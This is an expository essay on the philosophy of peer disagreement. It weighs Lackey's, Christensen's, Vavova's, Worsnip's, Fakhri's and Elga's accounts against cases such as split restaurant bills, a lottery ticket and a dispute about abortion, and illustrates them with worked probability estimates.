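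She might instead limit the immunity to the bare fact that a peer disagrees, and treat anything the peer adds as ordinary evidence. Besong finds this arbitrary, because Lackey would be relying on differences in what people know about their own condition while ignoring other differences in what they know. He also doubts that you could neatly separate the disagreement from what the peer adds, and extends another of Lackey's cases to show why. You are in the library with your friend Eva. You glance out of the window and think you see a magpie fly past, but Eva, who was also looking out, says that nothing did. Lackey thinks you may conclude that something is wrong with Eva, since you can be very sure that something flew past, even if you can't be sure it was a magpie.

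In Besong's continuation, Eva explains that engineering students have been testing holograms around the campus, including one of a bird, each visible only from certain angles. She says that last week she saw a dog among the bookcases that her friend couldn't see. You should now be less sure that anything flew past. But Besong argues that if you have already decided that something is wrong with Eva, you can discount what she says about the holograms too.

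That last step seems weak. You suspected Eva only because you had no better explanation for her denial, and now she has given you one. Someone who missed a bird because she was unwell would be unlikely to make up a student project that also includes a raccoon and a bear. Her story should restore much of your trust in her and lower your confidence that the bird is real. You should end up believing what you would have believed if she had mentioned the holograms before you looked out of the window.

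Besong also considers a repair that goes too far in the other direction. It makes a conviction immune unless your peer's evidence, if true, would defeat it. This gives the right answer about the twin and the holograms. But suppose you and Joe are splitting a lunch bill. You calculate that each share is $12, Joe calculates $15, and each of you gets the same answer as before on a calculator. Joe's evidence is that he did the sum correctly on his calculator. If that were true, you would be wrong, so the repair requires you to suspend judgement. Most philosophers, including Lackey, think you may stand by $12. You should weigh what a peer tells you by how much reason you have to trust it, rather than assume it is true.

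Lackey could give a better reply, because her argument was about explanations. She concluded that something was wrong with Edwin because that best explained his denial. Before Terence speaks, Keith can think of few ways he could be wrong about a student he knows well. Afterwards, an obvious explanation is that Keith saw John, which doesn't require anything to be wrong with either teacher. Keith's sobriety isn't evidence against this explanation, just as Lackey's sobriety wouldn't be evidence for Google Maps. On this reading, her account implies that Keith should become less confident.

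Besong allows that Lackey may have meant something like this, although he thinks her clearest statements favour the stronger reading. He finds a more moderate view in the work of Michael Bergmann, who also gives justified confidence an important role in disagreement. On the moderate view, conviction and personal information only sometimes entitle you to stand firm. Besong objects that nobody has said what determines when they do.

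That complaint is fair. You can't answer it by saying that you may stand firm whenever the other person still seems mistaken to you, since Terence may still seem mistaken to Keith. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, proposes that the difference lies in net resilience. A credence is resilient when new evidence doesn't easily change it. You might give heads a credence of 0.5 both for a coin you have seen tossed 10,000 times and for one you have never seen tossed, but five heads in a row should change your credence much more for the untested coin. This example doesn't explain what makes a credence resilient when the new evidence is a peer's denial.

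Besong discusses another proposal, on which you may stand firm if you are justified in thinking that your peer's confidence is less justified than yours. If you may use your own reasoning about the disputed question to show this, you can dismiss any peer who disagrees with any of your convictions. If Independence rules that reasoning out, he says, the proposal may no longer support the firm responses that made it attractive. Christensen accepts Independence and argues that you may stand firm in the extreme cases anyway.

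### When you have both checked the sum

Christensen is somewhat wary of intuitions about friends who get 2 + 2 wrong, because such cases are far-fetched. He mainly discusses a more realistic case, based on examples from Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances, in which you and a friend are again working out your shares of a restaurant bill. This time you do the sum carefully with pencil and paper and check it, then redo it on a calculator you know to be reliable and check it in several ways. You get $43 every time and feel alert throughout. Then your friend says $45. You saw her writing down numbers and pressing buttons, and she assures you that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and kept getting the same answer.

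Many people feel that you should lose very little confidence, and Christensen largely agrees. Sosa and Lackey take cases like this to count against Independence. You suspect your friend only because she got $45, and her answer looks suspicious only because your own calculations gave $43.

Christensen thinks you can reach the same suspicion in another way. Two people who both use such a reliable method will rarely sincerely report different answers, as with the common-sense check. So when your friend says $45, you have reason to think that something strange has happened, whichever answer is correct.

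Several things could explain such a disagreement. One of you may have had a bizarre mental breakdown that produced the same mistake by every method. One of you may be drunk, exhausted or in the middle of a psychotic episode, and only going through the motions of checking. Or one of you may be joking, lying for the thrill of it or taking part in a psychological experiment. You know that you didn't give a false answer for fun, and you can be fairly sure that you were paying attention. Most conditions that distort reasoning also come with warning signs, such as dizziness or the memory of having taken a drug. You are much less able to rule out these explanations for your colleague, so her answer is more likely to be wrong than yours.

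Since none of this relies on the answer you got, Christensen concludes that a conciliationist can make full use of personal information. Barker similarly thinks that Lackey's own argument gets around Independence without violating it. If so, her cases give no reason to abandon the principle, though she believes they do.

One objection is that you have the same personal information when you do the sum once in your head, and in that case you should move to about even odds. The two cases differ mainly in how confident you were to begin with, which suggests that your reasoning about the bill is what entitles you to stand firm.

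Christensen answers by comparing the possible explanations in each case. If you each did the sum once in your head, one of you has almost certainly made an everyday slip, and you can't tell from your personal information whether it was you. You can rule out that you are joking or on drugs, but these explanations are so improbable that ruling them out entitles you to favour your own answer only very slightly. Careful checking all but eliminates the everyday slip, so if you still disagree, nearly all the remaining explanations are strange ones, and your personal information bears on many of them. High confidence matters here because it usually goes with a reliable method.

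This is a large part of what Besong found missing from the moderate view. You may stand firm when the likely explanations of the disagreement are mostly ones you can rule out for yourself but not for the other person. Keith can't rule out that he saw a twin, so he should become less sure. Besong would rightly say that you still need to know how probable each explanation is, but rough figures are enough to show how the condition works.

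### How much your own sincerity is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that your friend has a 9 in 10,000 chance of giving a false answer as a joke, while you know that you aren't joking. Suppose also that each of you has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an impairment that ruins your arithmetic without your noticing. This example counts only the dinners at which one of you gives a wrong answer and the other a right one, and it leaves out the rare ones at which two things go wrong at once.

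In a million dinners, your friend will joke at 900, and each of you will have a hidden impairment at 100. If you each also make an honest mistake once in 50 dinners, that adds 20,000 wrong answers apiece. Your friend is then wrong at 21,000 dinners and you at 20,100. When you disagree, you should be about 51 percent confident in your own answer.

Now suppose you both check so carefully that each of you makes an honest mistake at only one dinner in a million. Of those million dinners, your friend is wrong at 1,001, nearly always because she is joking, and you are wrong at 101. If you disagree, you should be about 91 percent confident in your answer. If you then learn for certain that she isn't joking, each of you is wrong at 101 dinners, so your confidence should return to 50 percent.

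| Honest mistakes by each person | Could she be joking? | Dinners per million when she is wrong | Dinners per million when you are wrong | Confidence in your answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Yes | 21,000 | 20,100 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 2,000 | 1,100 | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 1,100 | 200 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | 1,001 | 101 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | No | 101 | 101 | 50% |

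In every row, you know that you aren't joking. Knowing this makes a difference of about one percentage point where honest mistakes are common. It starts to matter when honest mistakes are about as rare as jokes and impairments, and it matters most when honest mistakes are much rarer.

More checking would hardly raise your confidence above 91 percent. Even if neither of you made honest mistakes, your friend would still be wrong at 1,000 dinners and you at 100, because a hidden impairment would affect your checks as well as your original sum. Your odds of being right have fallen from about 9,900 to 1 before she spoke to about 10 to 1 now, a much bigger drop than most people's intuitions about the case allow. To stay above 99 percent, you would need to think that hidden impairments are far rarer than jokes. If they happened at only one dinner in a million, your friend would be wrong at 902 dinners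 and you at 2. That may well be nearer the truth, since people joke fairly often and hardly ever lose the ability to add without noticing.

Your friend can reduce your advantage by convincing you that she is sincere, but her word alone won't do much. As Christensen points out, assuring you with a straight face that she is serious could be part of the joke. If half of all jokers would do that, her assurance reduces the number of joking dinners from 900 to 450, and you should still be about 85 percent confident. If she then puts down $45 and leaves without a smile, and only one joker in nine would go that far, you should be about 67 percent confident.

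The calculation leaves out impairments that you would notice in yourself but might not notice in her, such as drunkenness. If these account for another 200 of her wrong answers, you should still be about 75 percent confident after ruling out a joke. But you would lose that advantage too if you found out that she was sober and well. Lackey's symmetry-breaker therefore depends on your ignorance about the other person and weakens as you learn more about her.

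The calculation assumes two people with nobody else to consult. But you already know that practically everyone agrees with you about 2 + 2, which is strong evidence that the hidden impairment, if there is one, is your colleague's. So it may seem absurd that you could ever be at even odds about whether 2 + 2 = 4, however sincere and healthy he turned out to be.

### When she says the same about you

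In *Disagreement*, Machuca (2024) objects that Edwin can use Lackey's argument against her. Edwin knows he is sober and sincere, and he knows less about Lackey. She thinks he is wrong even though he relies on his personal information, so she has to ask why she couldn't be wrong even though she relies on hers. Machuca concludes that Lackey should suspend judgement.

This seems too strong. Two card players who have seen only their own hands may each reasonably think that they are more likely to win. Each knows that the other is reasoning in the same way, and at most one of them will win, but neither is dogmatic, because they have seen different cards. Similarly, you know that you aren't joking and your friend knows that she isn't, so on the figures above you could each reasonably be 91 percent confident in your own answer. The symmetry that Machuca describes matters more as the conversation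 goes on, because the two of you are then, in effect, sharing your private evidence.

Machuca has a stronger case about impairment. People who hallucinate or have false memories often don't realize it, so feeling clear-headed is weaker evidence of being well than it seems. He also cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that we are often wrong or confused about our own conscious experience, including whether we dream in colour. But people who are wrong about their dreams can still know whether they are joking. Your personal information is therefore better evidence that you are sincere than that you are well.

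Lackey discusses a version of the lunch in which someone has secretly given Edwin a drug that makes him hallucinate, and he can't tell that anything is wrong. She grants that, from his point of view, his belief is as reasonable as hers. But she denies that the two beliefs are equally justified, because hers comes from seeing Estelle and his comes from a hallucination. Machuca replies that before she can rely on this difference, she needs a reason to think that she isn't the one who was drugged.

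He seems right, and her answer also departs from her own account. If people can't tell when they have taken the drug, she can't use her personal information to work out who has taken it. Her only advantage is that her belief did in fact come from a reliable process, and relying on that is much like Kelly's old claim that the person who has reasoned correctly may keep their belief. Suppose the host of last night's party confesses that he drugged either Lackey or Edwin but can't remember which. If the drug is as likely to make people see someone who isn't there as to make them miss someone who is, she should now think it about as likely as not that Estelle is there, however clearly she seems to see her. At an ordinary lunch she can dismiss Edwin's denial because jokes and noticeable illnesses are much more common than secret drugs.

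Few real disputes are like this one. Barker points out that healthy, sober people often make mistakes about politics, economics and philosophy, and even about what time a film starts. In those disputes, the argument from personal information doesn't apply, and on Lackey's account you should conciliate. Barker counts this against the account, because it was meant to avoid the widespread loss of confidence that conciliationism seems to require. Christensen expects the same result and isn't troubled by it. People almost never disagree about who is at the table or whether 2 + 2 = 4, so he sees no reason why standing firm there should entitle anyone to stand firm on controversial questions. On controversial questions, you also often know that your opponents are sincere and unimpaired. An economist who has defended an unpopular theory in print for twenty years is sincere, and if hundreds of her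 colleagues agree with her, they aren't all impaired.

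## A lottery ticket, a prime number and a nervous diner

Lackey's cases suggest that the more justified confidence you have, the less a peer's disagreement should move you. This fits the examples in which you are extremely confident, such as that your share of a dinner isn't $450 or that 2 + 2 = 4. Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, calls this view the Intuitive Thought and argues that it is wrong. You can have to give way to a peer even when you are almost certain with good reason, and you can rightly ignore her answer even when you have little confidence in your own.

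### A winning ticket

Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number that goes into the draw. Your friend has a ticket, and you are 99.9999 percent confident that it lost. You add up its numbers in your head and compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper. They don't match. Then your friend does the same and announces that she has won.

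Christensen thinks your confidence should fall very far, as long as you can discount the possibility that she is joking. He doesn't say how far, but you can estimate it. Suppose each of you gets such a sum wrong once in 100 times, and any wrong total has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the winning number. For your friend to be right, the ticket must have won (one in a million) and you must have added wrongly (one in 100). For her to be wrong, she must have added wrongly (one in 100) and her total must have matched the winning number (one in a million). Each combination has a chance of one in 100 million, so you should now think it about as likely as not that she has won.

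The lottery case counts against the Intuitive Thought only if you have good reason to think that your friend is serious and has read the newspaper correctly. Suppose people falsely announce a win on one losing ticket in 10,000, as a joke or because they misread the newspaper. A false announcement is then about 10,000 times as likely as a real win that you missed, so you could stay about 99.99 percent confident that the ticket lost. Most of us would probably react that way to a real friend.

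Christensen explains the case by the reasoning behind each person's opinion. Nearly all your confidence comes from the odds of the lottery, which your friend knows as well as you do. You differ only in how you added up the ticket, and you have no reason to think she did it worse. When she said $450, by contrast, your confidence came from a check she seemed to have skipped.

### Seeing that a number is prime

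Christensen anticipates the suspicion that the force of your own reason is really what entitles you to dismiss your friend's answer of $450, and that the talk of reliable kinds of reasoning merely disguises this. To test this, he needs a case in which your reason is just as compelling but you have no grounds for blaming your friend. He admits that such cases are hard to find.

His example draws on some people with savant syndrome, who can do very difficult calculations in their heads quickly and accurately. Some of them aren't aware of following any method and seem just to "see" the answer. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described people like this in 1985. Suppose you and your friend can both see in this way whether an eight-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly. Each of you is wrong on rare occasions. You both look at the same number, and it seems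 prime to you but not prime to your friend.

Christensen thinks that if you can rule out jokes, drink and tiredness, you should move toward your friend's view, even though you still seem to see that the number is prime, because you know that she used the same ability as you and that her record is as good as yours. He concludes that the force of your own reasoning isn't enough to justify dismissing a peer, even when dismissing her is reasonable.

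Your confidence in your own answer may have to fall below 50 percent. About one eight-digit number in 18 is prime. If this one was picked at random, and you both make mistakes about primes as often as about other numbers, your two verdicts cancel out, which leaves the original one chance in 18. Your confidence that the number is prime should then fall from near certainty to about 6 percent. If you had been the one who said it wasn't prime, you could have stayed about 94 percent confident, even though your answer would have seemed no more obvious to you.

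Vavova's SuperMath example is more ordinary. You and your friend are both exceptionally good at percentages and rarely get a bill wrong, but this time you say $43 and she says $44. Vavova thinks you should lose confidence just as you would if you were both merely competent, because you are still fallible and her answer of $44 gives you no reason to think she is drunk or joking.

This is right if a slip is still the most likely explanation, but when you are both extremely good at sums, a joke may be more likely. On the earlier figures for jokes and hidden impairments, if each of you made an honest mistake at only one dinner in 10,000, you could be 85 percent confident in your answer, because most of your friend's wrong answers would be jokes. Vavova could reply that $44 wouldn't be much of a joke. If only one joker in ten would choose a figure so close to the right one, your confidence should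 be about 59 percent. So her verdict depends on both how close the two answers are and how good you both are at sums.

### A bad calculator who may stand firm

In Vavova's BadMath, you are bad at arithmetic, especially percentages, and you worry so much about undertipping that working out a tip makes you nervous and even more likely to get it wrong. You are out with six friends and calculate that each person owes $43. Your friend Smith says $385.

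You shouldn't have been very confident in $43 to begin with. But Vavova thinks Smith's answer should have little effect on whatever confidence you had, even if Smith is a mathematical genius who never worries about tips. Smith is more likely to be joking or drunk than to be right, since seven people owing $385 each would come to almost $2,700.

You might object that you are highly confident that you don't each owe hundreds of dollars. Vavova agrees that this matters but doubts that it is enough to defend the Intuitive Thought. Your confidence that the share isn't $385 depends on several other things you know, and she thinks a principle that accounted for them all would be too long and convoluted to be useful.

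The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. BadMath shows that you can dismiss Smith's answer without much confidence in your own, but it doesn't show that you could do so without being confident that Smith's is wrong. It is hard to see how any case could show that, because dismissing an answer involves staying confident that it is wrong. The main problem with the amended principle is that it doesn't explain when you may stay confident. Before your friend said that her lottery ticket had won, you were also highly confident that it had lost.

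Smith's answer may also be more informative than Vavova allows. A misplaced decimal point could explain it, as with $450, so you may have to take $38.50 seriously even though you can dismiss $385.

The cases differ in how likely your friend would be to give her answer if it were wrong. A sincere, sober person who is good at sums will sometimes say $44 when the answer is $43, and you are just as likely to make the opposite mistake. She will hardly ever add up a losing ticket and get the winning number, so her announcement can outweigh odds of a million to one. A wrong answer of $385 is rare too, but jokes, drink and misplaced decimal points are much more common than dinners at which seven friends each owe that much.

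Vavova quotes Lackey as saying that the revision a disagreement requires "tracks the amount of justified confidence present", which sounds like the Intuitive Thought. But Vavova adds in a footnote that Lackey later qualifies this in ways that avoid some of the counterexamples. On Lackey's full account, to hold your ground you also need personal information that makes the other person's error more likely than yours. Knowing that you are sober and sincere doesn't help you decide who slipped in adding up a lottery ticket, or whose sense of primes failed. Her account therefore implies that you should give way in both cases, and in SuperMath too if a slip is the likely explanation. It can also deal with BadMath if you apply it to the question of whether the share is $385, because you have a great deal of justified confidence that it isn't and you know that you aren't drunk or joking.

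So the four cases refute the remark Vavova quotes, taken by itself, but not Lackey's full account. Worsnip makes a related criticism of the emphasis on confidence. If you start out very confident, you may end up more confident than someone who started lower, but that doesn't explain why you should reduce your confidence by less. Your confidence may even depend on not expecting disagreement. For example, you can consistently be 99.9999 percent confident that a ticket lost and think the chance would drop to 50 percent if a careful friend said it won, because you think she is very unlikely to say so.

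### Disagreement you expected

Vavova builds her own account on what you expected before you learned of the disagreement. She begins with an urn of 100 black or white marbles. You take one out at random and it is black. If you believed all the marbles were black, you have no reason to change your mind. If you believed they were all white, you should be shocked, and you must change your mind even if you had excellent reasons for your belief.

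She then replaces the marbles with people. You have 100 peers on some question, and you call one at random, who disagrees with you. If a reputable survey had told you that all 100 agreed with you, this should come as a shock. You would have to revise your estimate of how many agree, and that should affect your confidence in your answer, because both depend on how clear you think the evidence is. The clearer it is, the more confident you can be and the more agreement you should expect from your peers.

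Suppose you are 95 percent sure that the evidence on some question is clear. If it is clear, 99 in 100 of your peers will agree with you, and if it is murky, only half will. You ask one at random and she disagrees. Your confidence that the evidence is clear should fall to about 28 percent. If you had started out 95 percent sure that it was murky, her disagreement would have raised your confidence only slightly, to 99.9 percent.

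High confidence can therefore make a disagreement matter more. Vavova (2010) had already argued this in her doctoral thesis, *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, on the grounds that we shouldn't expect disagreement about claims that deserve high confidence. Someone who is modestly confident about a murky question has less reason to lower her confidence. If she has already allowed for the chance that she is wrong, another dissenter gives her little new information.

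This seems to get the restaurant cases backwards, since $385 is much more surprising than $44 and yet matters less. Vavova answers that you have expectations about how people will disagree with you, as well as whether they will. Before dinner, you already think that a friend who gives a wildly different answer is more likely to be joking, lying or drunk than to have sincerely calculated it. So when Smith says $385, you learn something surprising about Smith, but you have no such explanation when your friend says $44, and you learn that you might be wrong.

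Vavova's example of a harder question is whether the death penalty deters crime. We may know that the relevant evidence is crime statistics and that statisticians can analyse them, but there may be too many charts to take in, or our politics may bias us. She thinks moral questions, such as whether abortion is permissible, are usually even less clear. People who recognize this and have lowered their confidence accordingly needn't lower it again whenever they meet a peer who disagrees. She adds that this makes conciliationism less sceptical than it seems. Disagreement should most reduce our confidence in the beliefs that deserve the most confidence, but we rarely encounter disagreement about those, and where disagreement is common, our confidence should already have been low.

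That does little to help anyone who hoped to remain confident about controversial questions, as Vavova acknowledges. She thinks most of us are irrationally overconfident about difficult factual, political, moral and philosophical issues. A statistician may be 95 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime while knowing that equally able statisticians are divided. When another one disagrees with her, she can't dismiss him by saying she expected it, because she should have taken that expectation into account before she became 95 percent sure.

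It also matters why you expected the disagreement. You may expect a father to insist that his daughter is the best violinist in her school, but expecting this is no reason to be less confident, even before he says it, that she isn't. Vavova's argument is about peers, and if you expect peers to disagree with you, you must also expect to be wrong fairly often.

### A stranger who believes in lizards

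Worsnip thinks your response to a disagreement should depend on how firmly you can judge each person's reliability. He imagines meeting David at a philosophy conference in Washington. They chat about the weather and the conference programme, and Worsnip has no reason to think David less reliable than himself. When Worsnip mentions that he plans to visit the White House, David warns him not to go because, he says, a sinister race of disguised lizards runs the US government.

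Worsnip says he should lower his opinion of David and hardly change his view about the lizards, which is surely right. He explains this by net resilience, which is how much more your estimate of your own reliability resists new evidence than your estimate of the other person's does. The explanation depends on the resilience of these estimates, not of your credence in the disputed claim. Worsnip knows a lot about his own record, but his estimate of David's reliability comes from a few minutes of small talk. He might think the two of them equally reliable, but it would take much less evidence to change his mind about David than about himself.

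You should mainly lower your estimate of the other person when net resilience is high, and your credence in your own answer when it is low, as with a friend whose arithmetic you know well. Worsnip thinks most disputes call for some of each, since people nearly always know their own record better than anyone else's. He cites one of Christensen's examples, evidently the lottery, as a case in which you have overwhelming evidence but low net resilience. That fits, because you know your friend's skill at addition about as well as your own.

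Worsnip discusses an objection based on the work of the philosopher Roger White. White agrees that a disagreement should lower your estimate of someone whose reliability you are less sure of. But he thinks that if you expected the two of you to be equally reliable, you should still end up at even odds on the disputed question. Worsnip finds this incredible, since it would require him to have a credence of 0.5 in the claim about the lizards.

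You can test the objection with figures that Worsnip adapts from White. You know you are right 90 percent of the time. Your friend is right 95, 90 or 85 percent of the time, and you have no idea which, so your best estimate for her is also 90 percent. Worsnip points out that you will disagree more often if she is less reliable, so a disagreement should lower your estimate of her. The table uses the same figures to show who is likely to be right in the dispute itself, which Worsnip doesn't work out. It covers yes-or-no questions, with 1,000 for each possibility, and assumes that your mistakes are unrelated to hers.

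| How often she is right | Disagreements | Disputes in which you are right | Disputes in which she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 95 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 85% | 220 | 135 | 85 |
| All 3,000 questions | 540 | 270 | 270 |

You are right in exactly half of the disputes, so White's point holds for this example. Your estimate of how often your friend is right should fall from 90 percent to about 89.3 percent, and if you disagree again on another question, you can be about 52 percent confident in your answer. But in the first dispute you should be only 50 percent confident, even though you know your own reliability exactly and can only guess at hers.

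Worsnip says it would be bizarre to think your verdicts more reliable than David's and yet be no more confident in your own than in his. The table shows why this can make sense. You lower your estimate of your friend's reliability because there is now an even chance that she got this question wrong. If you used that lower estimate as a further reason to doubt her answer to the same question, you would be counting the disagreement twice.

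His reply to White is that you shouldn't use your old estimate of someone's reliability if the disagreement itself gives you reason to revise it. He gives the example of a person who is usually right about mathematics but one day sings her answer to the tune of Verdi's *Requiem* while throwing a bucket of anchovies over her own head. You should obviously trust that answer less than her record would suggest, because people who have gone mad are much more likely to behave like this than people who haven't. Believing in lizard rulers is also a sign that something has gone badly wrong with a person's judgement, but an answer of $44 is not.

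So David doesn't have to be a stranger. If a friend you had trusted for twenty years told you about the lizards, you would worry about your friend and still not believe in the lizards. Worsnip could say that net resilience is fairly high even then, because you can rule out a temporary fit of madness in yourself better than in your friend. He makes this point himself about people who get very easy sums wrong. But then you have to think about what could have led your friend to say such a thing before you can tell how high the net resilience is, and by that point you already know whether to dismiss the claim.

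### How sure you are that she is your peer

In the standard cases, philosophers stipulate that the other person is your peer. In *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, Fakhri (2021) objects that this ignores how strong your evidence for that is. He proposes weighing your reasons for thinking she is your peer against your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake. If they are about equally strong, you should give both answers equal weight. If your reasons for thinking she is your peer are much stronger, you should become much less confident in your answer. If they are much weaker, you may keep your answer and doubt that she is your peer.

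Fakhri counts only evidence that you have, or would have if you took reasonable care. If you miscopied an equation because you barely glanced at it, you can't defend your answer by saying it follows from what you wrote down. How much care is reasonable depends on the situation. You don't need to check a restaurant bill three times, but he thinks you should if you're working out the price of nuclear warheads.

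He thinks his rule explains why you may dismiss your friend's answer if it's $450 but not if it's $45, since you have better evidence that $450 is wrong than that your friend is your peer. He doubts Christensen's explanation, because we could stipulate that neither of you compared the answer with the total. He also says that if your friend is your peer, you have no reason to think she skipped the comparison. But a good track record doesn't show that someone makes the comparison every time. And if you also hadn't noticed that $450 was more than the whole bill, it would be much less obvious that you could dismiss it.

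The lottery is a serious problem for Fakhri's rule. Before your friend adds up her ticket, your evidence gives odds of a million to one that it lost. Your evidence that she is as good at sums as you are is much weaker, even if you have seen her add correctly at a few dozen dinners. Fakhri's rule therefore implies that you should keep believing the ticket lost and think less of her arithmetic. SuperMath raises the same problem if your evidence for $43 is better than your evidence that your friend is as good with percentages as you are.

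BadMath causes the opposite problem. You have poor evidence for $43 and excellent evidence that Smith is at least as good at sums as you are, so it seems you should give up most of your confidence in $43. Fakhri could say you should weigh your reasons for thinking $385 is wrong, rather than your reasons for thinking $43 is right. You could then dismiss $385, but this wouldn't help with the lottery, where the dispute is over whether the ticket won. For the lottery, he would have to say your friend's announcement weakens your reasons for thinking the ticket lost before you weigh them. But you would then have to decide how much her announcement should count before applying a rule that was meant to settle that question.

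Fakhri is right that your evidence about the other person matters, but weak evidence that someone is your equal isn't evidence that she is worse than you. Suppose a stranger at the next table looks at your bill and says $45. She could be an accountant or someone who never learned percentages. Not knowing her is no reason to favour your own answer of $43, unless you have reason to think she is more likely to be bad at sums than good.

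## Friends whose dispute about abortion involves everything else

Nobody can check answers about abortion the way you can check a stranger's sums with a calculator, and people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about much else. Elga uses such a dispute to answer a common objection to the equal weight view. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about almost every political and philosophical question, so the view seems to require you to give up nearly all your convictions. He agrees that this would be absurd but denies that the view requires it.

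His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, as Independence requires, she still expects Beth to get it wrong. Beth may be intelligent, honest and well informed, but Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to consider the two of them equally likely to be right.

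If you and a friend disagree about the product of 5,243,324 and 922, you can judge how good she is at multiplication from her training and past answers, without having any opinion about this product. You can likewise check her record with restaurant bills without having an opinion about the bill in dispute. Ann has no such record for Beth's moral judgment, so she can only compare Beth's moral opinions with her own.

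On Elga's view, disagreement from someone like Beth can even make you more confident. Suppose Ann is 80 percent confident that abortion is permissible and thinks Beth gets questions like this right only 30 percent of the time. When Beth says it's impermissible, Ann's confidence should rise to about 90 percent.

The obvious objection is that Beth also disputes the opinions Ann is using to judge her. Judging Beth this way looks like the bootstrapping that Elga himself rejected, in which you come to distrust a friend's eyesight just by comparing her verdicts with yours. Perhaps Ann should treat abortion and everything connected with it as one large dispute, and give Beth's side equal weight.

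Elga replies that once Ann sets all of that aside, there is no fact of the matter about what she thinks of Beth's moral judgement. He compares this to your opinion of Jennifer Lopez. If you had met her and read about her in the tabloids, you could say what you would think of her without the tabloids. But you couldn't say what you would think of her without your belief that the Earth exists, because too much of your other thinking depends on it. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, etiquette and film criticism, but Ann's opinion about whether such abilities make someone good at ethics is itself part of her moral outlook. So the equal weight view doesn't settle how Ann should respond to the larger dispute, and doesn't require her to conciliate. Elga thinks the same may be true of a dispute with a friend who denies that 1 + 1 = 2.

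He accepts that if Ann and Beth shared much of their political outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related issues, Ann might well have to give Beth's view significant weight. He says such cases are only a small portion of disputes about hotly contested matters, but he gives no evidence for this. Plenty of people disagree about abortion with relatives who vote the same way.

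Elga's reply also has trouble with friends who haven't yet discussed anything. Suppose Ann and Beth meet as students, and Ann thinks Beth is as good at ethics as she is. They disagree about souls, so Ann moves to even odds. Then they disagree about the infants, and she does the same. By the time they get to abortion, Ann hasn't found Beth mistaken about anything, so she still considers her a peer. If Ann had made up her mind about everything before they met, she would have counted many of Beth's views as mistakes. Elga can say that the order shouldn't matter, because he wants Ann to set her reasoning aside, not to remember what she thought before she reasoned. But then he has to explain why Ann's initial good opinion of Beth doesn't count.

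### When no independent grounds remain

Christensen doubts that Ann would have no opinion of Beth's reliability. Ann knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which is some evidence of it. He also points out that the pressure to conciliate seems to weaken gradually as a dispute gets wider. It's hard to see how Elga's account could explain a gradual change, since either there is a fact about Ann's opinion or there isn't.

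He imagines a man in an aluminium foil hat to see what should happen when almost nothing undisputed is left. The man says that most people are massively deluded, and that Elvis, whose image he saw in his morning waffle, told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. You can't dismiss him by appealing to your own sanity, because he disputes that too. Independence covers how to assess him, but not how to respond when you have almost nothing to base the assessment on.

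Christensen considers two rules for how far to move toward the view of someone who disagrees with you. Under the first, you must move to the extent that you lack good independent reason to think you are better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly. Under the second, you must move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed and as likely to have reasoned correctly as you. Both rules put you at about even odds when you and your friend disagree over whether the answer is $43 or $45, but they give opposite results for the man in the foil hat. Under the first, you must doubt nearly everything, since you have no independent reason to trust yourself either, while under the second you can ignore him. Christensen prefers the second, because the first would require you to refute the sceptic without begging the question.

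This doesn't yet explain why a lack of evidence should favour you. In his later work on formulating Independence, Christensen suggests that people have some default entitlement to trust their own thinking without first showing that it is reliable. It seems impossible to base beliefs rationally on a source you can't rationally trust, so someone who had to show their reliability first could never begin. Evidence that you are drunk or biased can undermine this entitlement, and so can a disagreement, but only to the extent that you have substantial independent reason to trust the other person.

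His test for Independence makes the choice between the rules more precise. Setting aside what the arguments show, Ann should ask how likely it is that abortion is permissible, given that someone like her became confident that it is and someone like Beth became confident that it isn't. Suppose default trust entitles Ann to be 90 percent confident. If she has no reason to think Beth does better than a coin toss, she can stay at 90 percent. If she has independent reason to think Beth is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, she should drop to about 79 percent. If that figure for Beth is 90 percent, Ann should drop to 50 percent.

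So when Ann has no evidence about her own reliability or Beth's, the second rule in effect treats her as fairly reliable and Beth as no more reliable than a coin toss. In a note, Elga mentions an argument against this by the philosopher Richard Foley. People everywhere have broadly similar minds and surroundings, so you have some reason to trust even a stranger. If Ann may trust her own thinking without proof, it's hard to see why she should give Beth's no credit at all. Perhaps she may still favour herself a little, because she can't avoid relying on her own mind but can avoid relying on Beth's. But Beth is a capable friend who knows the arguments, so Ann should probably be much less confident than she was.

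You can also judge the other person in some disputes that involve a great deal of other evidence. Christensen describes Dora, who thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, and Esa, who thinks a meteor did. Their dispute involves geology, biology, astronomy and archaeology, and nobody could list everything that bears on it. But each has good reason to think that the other is about as educated, diligent and well read as she is, and they agree that these qualities make someone good at such questions. Dora should therefore become much less confident. Ann's difficulty is that she and Beth may not even agree about what makes someone a good judge of ethics.

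### A Holocaust denier

In *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment* (2013), Kelly argues that we have good reason to reject Independence, and one of his cases is a Holocaust denier. The overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened seems an excellent reason to think that anyone who denies it is a bad judge of the matter. But your belief rests on that evidence, so under Independence you can't use it to show that the denier is unreliable. If you know nothing else about him, you may then seem to have no grounds for trusting him less than yourself.

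Under Christensen's second rule, you don't have to change your view, because you have no good reason to think this man is your equal. This defence is weak because it lets you ignore him but not call him unreliable, even though he obviously is.

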